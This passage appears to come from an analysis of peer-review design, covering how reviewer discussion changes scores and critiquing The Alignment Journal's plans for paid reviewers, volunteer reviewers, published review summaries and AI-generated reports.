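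The paper is rejected under the mean and the median with or without the revision, so a conference that uses either rule might conclude that the discussion changed nothing. Under the other three rules, the revision removes the paper's chance of acceptance. Under the isotonic mechanism, it also causes the author's second paper to be rejected by lowering its score from 5.0 to 4.75, although none of that paper's reviewers changed their minds.

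The revised scores no longer show that one reviewer thought the paper was excellent, or that another liked it less than the rest. Their standard deviation drops from 1.9 to 0.4. An area chair who sees only 5, 4, 4 and 4 would assume that four people found the paper mediocre, and would have no reason to ask what the first reviewer saw in it.

### Why discussion is still worth having

The revision might have been right, however. Suppose the paper presents a lie detector, and the first reviewer gave it an 8 because she thought the authors had tested it on models it wasn't trained on. A colleague shows her that they hadn't, and she drops to 5. A conference that used only initial scores would keep her mistake. The advocate rule would accept the paper because of it, and averaging would reduce the error but still leave the mean three-quarters of a point too high.

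The three critics could equally be the ones who are mistaken. If they overlooked an appendix that answers their objection, discussion should raise their scores towards the 8. No formula applied to 8, 4, 4 and 3 can distinguish these cases, because doing so requires checking the paper.

There is some evidence that people do correct each other in this way. In TASTE, about a third of the disagreements between alignment researchers came from misreadings, unfamiliar earlier work or confusing text. The repliCATS participants improved about twice as many estimates as they made worse. Discussion can also reveal that two reviewers mean different things by a score of 4, which is why Tan and colleagues describe discussion as a manual way to correct miscalibrated scores.

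A conference can keep the benefit of discussion and still preserve reviewers' first scores. Reviewers would score alone, discuss their reasons, and then revise privately, seeing each other's new scores only after everyone had submitted. Anyone who changed a score would explain why. If a reviewer who went from an 8 to a 5 wrote that she had misread how the authors tested their detector, the area chair could check this and use the 5. If she wrote only that the others seemed unconvinced, the area chair should still take the 8 seriously and ask her what she had liked about the paper.

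## The Alignment Journal's review design

A new journal for alignment research has adopted some of these safeguards and decided against others. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that it was open for submissions. Its founders, who had criticised conference reviewing, hope to improve on it by paying reviewers, recruiting them from the whole field and publishing a summary of their opinions.

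The Alignment Journal's founders chose a journal over a conference partly so that authors could submit at any time and editors could look for reviewers in neighbouring disciplines. A week later, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) dropped its single annual deadline for a similar reason. Assigning every reviewer at once had meant choosing them by availability, not necessarily by expertise.

### What the journal publishes and who decides

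The Alignment Journal aims to address the challenges of designing AI that is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, and aligned with human values. It is mainly for theoretical and conceptual work. A paper's claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim could be a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim, so a paper that only reported how well a tool detects lies in one model would probably not qualify.

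The journal has three main criteria for acceptance. Correctness means that the claims deserve belief and that the paper gives its caveats due prominence. Insight means that the paper advances a principled understanding of intelligent systems. Value means that the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This wording could help unusual work, because a reviewer can argue that a few people badly need a paper even if her colleagues have no use for it. But insight and value are harder to check than correctness, so they leave more room for deference.

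A senior editorial board of eight makes the scholarly decisions. Its members include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of safe agents. For each paper, a senior editor usually recruits an action editor, who leads the review much as an area chair does at a conference. The full board hears appeals. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson, give strategic advice but don't normally handle papers. An adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints against the editors.

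### Rules in force and tentative plans

The founders published detailed plans in spring 2026, before the board existed in its present form. By October some of these had become policy.

| Feature | Status at the opening |
|---|---|
| The journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for being early | In force |
| Researchers can volunteer to review a listed paper | In force |
| Every paper appears with a review summary | In force |
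| Authors must post a preprint under their own names | In force |
| Editors usually invite at most one reviewer suggested by the authors | Spring plan |
| Discussion is confidential, and reviewers' names appear by default if the paper is accepted | Spring plan |
| Reviewers see the journal's AI report only after posting their own | Spring plan |
| Specific payments for length, quality and speed | Spring plan |

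The founders called the plans tentative and asked for objections, so the details may have changed. Nobody has yet measured how the rules affect the journal's reviewers, so any view of their effects is inferred from the design and from experiments elsewhere.

### Who reviews a paper

The Alignment Journal plans to let editors invite anyone in the field to review, with a language model suggesting candidates. This could make reviewers' errors less correlated if editors combine people with different training, such as an alignment researcher and a game theorist who has never worked on alignment. But a model used for every paper may keep suggesting the same well-known people.

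Small panels weaken the limit on authors' suggestions. When the Alignment Journal opened, its site listed four papers under review, three with places for two reviewers and one with places for three. One reviewer suggested by the authors would be half of a two-person panel.

The site invites researchers to nominate themselves to review any of these papers. One of the four extends a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their environment. A volunteer who had tried to prove the same extension might quickly find a gap in the argument, but she might also want her own version to appear first. Another volunteer might have been recommending the preprint for months.

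The founders reply that editors will assess volunteers' expertise like anyone else's, and that interest in a paper is a powerful motive for reviewing it well. They think the potential bias is no worse than with reviewers suggested by authors, and probably much smaller. They also cite *SciPost Physics*, a successful journal that publicly invites researchers to report on papers under review. The comparison with author-suggested reviewers is reasonable, but a panel could include both kinds. If it pairs a reviewer the author suggested with a volunteer who admires the paper, the editor has two favourable reviews from people who may share the same assumptions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, two reviewers provide only as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Editors could reduce the risk by giving volunteers at most one place and asking them what they have already said publicly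 about the paper.

Listing papers also lets outsiders work out which ones the journal reviewed but never published. That could influence reviewers elsewhere, since novice reviewers in an earlier trial gave lower scores to papers they believed another conference had rejected. The founders admit that the prospect might deter some authors, but say that several machine learning conferences already make rejections public and that feedback on the idea had been much more positive than negative.

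### Whose names are visible

Under the spring plan, reviewers stay anonymous and the discussion stays confidential while a paper is under review. The founders mean these rules to help people speak honestly and to protect junior reviewers from reprisals. The UAI trial suggests that reviewers will defer less to rank if their names are also hidden from each other.

Publishing reviewers' names when a paper is accepted gives them credit and a reason not to approve a bad paper. It may also make a junior reviewer soften her criticism of a senior author, because her name will appear if the paper is accepted despite her objections, though not if it is rejected. The founders recognise part of this problem, noting that a reviewer could still unjustly block a good paper without being identified.

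The journal does not anonymize authors. Its founders consider anonymity hopeless now that most papers appear as preprints and language models can help guess who wrote the rest. They may be right about a field this small. But most of the ICML reviewers surveyed about preprints had not seen them outside the review process, whereas everyone reviewing for this journal can know who wrote the paper, so the authors' reputation could influence the whole panel.

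### The trial run at ODYSSEY

The founders tested payments and summaries on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on the mathematics of alignment. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by turning the review discussion into what the founders then called a reviewer abstract. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews each, and the total came to about $850 per paper.

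The first reports were prompt, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. The founders took this as a possible reason to pay for the whole exchange instead of just the first report. They also said they couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadlines. When they described the trial in spring 2026, they had not yet paid the reviewers or surveyed them, so the trial is weak evidence about whether payment works.

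The founders had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the summaries, but there was very little conflict. The three summaries they published as examples contain criticism. One calls the paper's main result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", and another calls the paper heavy on algebra relative to intuition. However, the founders picked these examples, and an author whose paper has just been accepted has good reason not to argue.

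### What the payments reward

The founders proposed paying the journal's reviewers $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if the review is excellent. A reviewer would get another $100 for each week they beat a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary. For a 20-page paper, a reviewer would earn $500, or $1,000 for an excellent review, before any payments for speed or the summary.

| Review | Payment |
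|---|---|
| Standard, on the deadline | $500 |
| Standard, one week early | $600 |
| Standard, three weeks early | $800 |
| Excellent, on the deadline | $1,000 |
| Excellent, two weeks early, plus the summary | $1,500 |

These sums sensibly reward quality more than speed. A reviewer in a hurry is more likely to rely on the authors' reputation or a chatbot's opinion, which her colleagues may also be relying on. Paying for a fast discussion, as the ODYSSEY experience might suggest, would be riskier because it would reward reviewers for giving in, which is the quickest way to end a disagreement.

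If the action editor decides after the discussion which reviews are excellent enough to earn the quality payment, a reviewer has $500 at stake and a reason not to annoy the editor. The founders foresee disputes over these judgements, suspicion that positive and negative reviews earn different amounts, and editors who favour their friends. They intend to adjust or abandon the payments if they see bad effects. Editors could avoid some of these problems by grading the first reports before anyone discusses the paper.

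The founders also floated dividing a pot of money according to what reviewers think of each other's reviews. Suppose three reviewers share $1,500, and each divides ten points between the other two reviews. Two of them like the paper and the third thinks its central proof fails. If the two supporters each give seven points to the other and three to the critic, and the critic divides hers equally, the supporters get $600 each and the critic gets $300. If she had agreed with them and everyone had divided their points equally, she would have received $500, which is $200 more.

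If the supporters recognised that she had found a real error and each gave her seven points, the same scheme would pay her $700. Its effect therefore depends on whether reviewers award points for the checking or for the verdict, and people who have just been contradicted may not judge this well. The founders mentioned the idea only as a possibility and didn't include it in their proposed schedule.

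Payment will also attract some people more than others. Many government employees, including those at the UK's AI Security Institute, can't accept it, and neither can some foreign students. The founders plan to let reviewers send the money to a charity instead, but admit this is a much weaker incentive. If people who can't be paid review less often, the panels will draw on a narrower range of experience.

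### One reviewer's account of the paper

The published summary is meant to tell readers what a paper contributes, where it is weak and who should read it. The editor asks one reviewer to write it, and that reviewer can use material from the whole review process. Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't get a change they want.

This preserves much more of the review than an acceptance decision alone. ODYSSEY instructed reviewers to avoid an overall assessment and to describe specific deficiencies instead of calling something weak. Readers then get reasons they can weigh for themselves. Reviewers may also check their reasons more carefully if they know these will be public.

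But one reviewer chooses which reasons to include. If she thought the theorem was important and her colleague thought its assumptions were absurd, she might give the assumptions half a sentence. The founders hope the summaries will help the editorial board compare papers for awards, so her emphasis could also influence which papers win. The founders concede that a reviewer may just repeat her first report, because rewriting it takes work and means openly admitting that she changed her mind.

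Some people suggested to the founders that an editor might write a more neutral summary. The founders answered that the editors are unpaid, know each paper less well than the reviewers do, and come from a smaller group. They would also rather choose the writer at the end, when it is clearer who assessed the paper best. These are fair reasons for having a reviewer write the summary, but the journal could still let the other reviewers add a sentence or two of disagreement.

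The summary also gives reviewers a small stake in acceptance, because only accepted papers get one. If two reviewers are equally likely to be chosen to write it, acceptance is worth an average of $150 to each, as well as public credit. That is unlikely to sway a reviewer who has found a broken proof, but it could matter to one who is undecided.

### What reviewers see before they report

The Alignment Journal plans to let reviewers use any AI tools they like, and may also buy a report on each paper from a specialised service. One such service, Refine, takes about half an hour and costs $30 to $50 per paper. Reviewers would see the AI report only after posting their own, so they don't anchor on it. The founders accept that this will waste some time when the AI raises a point reviewers would have wanted to address from the start.

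The delay is worthwhile despite that drawback, because different models often make the same mistakes. However, it doesn't prevent both reviewers from asking the same chatbot about the paper before they see the report. The editor may also have read an AI report before choosing the reviewers, since the founders are considering using a version of Refine's report in the initial screening of submissions. An editor who has read that a proof looks doubtful might choose reviewers with that doubt in mind, or mention it in the invitation.

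The founders would also like to offer reviewers private AI feedback on their drafts, as ICLR did in 2025. Editors would check the feedback first, which should catch bad suggestions but would also let an editor influence a review before the reviewer had submitted it.

Reviewers will probably be able to ask the authors clarifying questions before writing their first report. This could prevent a misreading from becoming a first opinion that the reviewer then has to abandon. But if the other reviewer could see the questions, she would learn her colleague's concerns before forming her own opinion. The journal could keep each exchange private until both reviewers had submitted their reports.

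### Data that would reveal influence between reviewers

The founders have promised to publish aggregated data about the process as far as confidentiality allows. They plan to judge the payments by how promptly reviews arrive, whether editors agree on the reviews' quality, and how satisfied authors are. A panel could do well on all three measures even if the second reviewer always deferred to the first.

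To detect that, the journal would need to record each reviewer's recommendation before and after the discussion, preferably with separate ratings for correctness, insight and value. The founders think publishing average scores would suggest more precision than peer review can provide, but the journal could leave these ratings out of the published paper. It could then report how often reviewers moved closer to agreement and what reasons they gave. It could also report whether volunteers and reviewers suggested by authors were more favourable than the rest, and whether editors gave the "excellent" bonus more often to reviewers who agreed with the final decision.

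It would be even more informative to measure the panel's agreement with a reviewer outside the discussion. For a random sample of papers, the journal could pay one extra reviewer to write a report without joining the discussion. It could then check whether discussion brought the panel closer to her view or only made its members agree more with each other. At $600 a review, this would cost $18,000 for 30 papers.

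A small journal will learn slowly from such figures. With 50 papers and two reviewers per paper, a measured correlation of 0.2 between the two reviewers' initial ratings would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.45. The journal may have to combine several years of data, which would also make it harder for readers to work out who had reviewed which paper.
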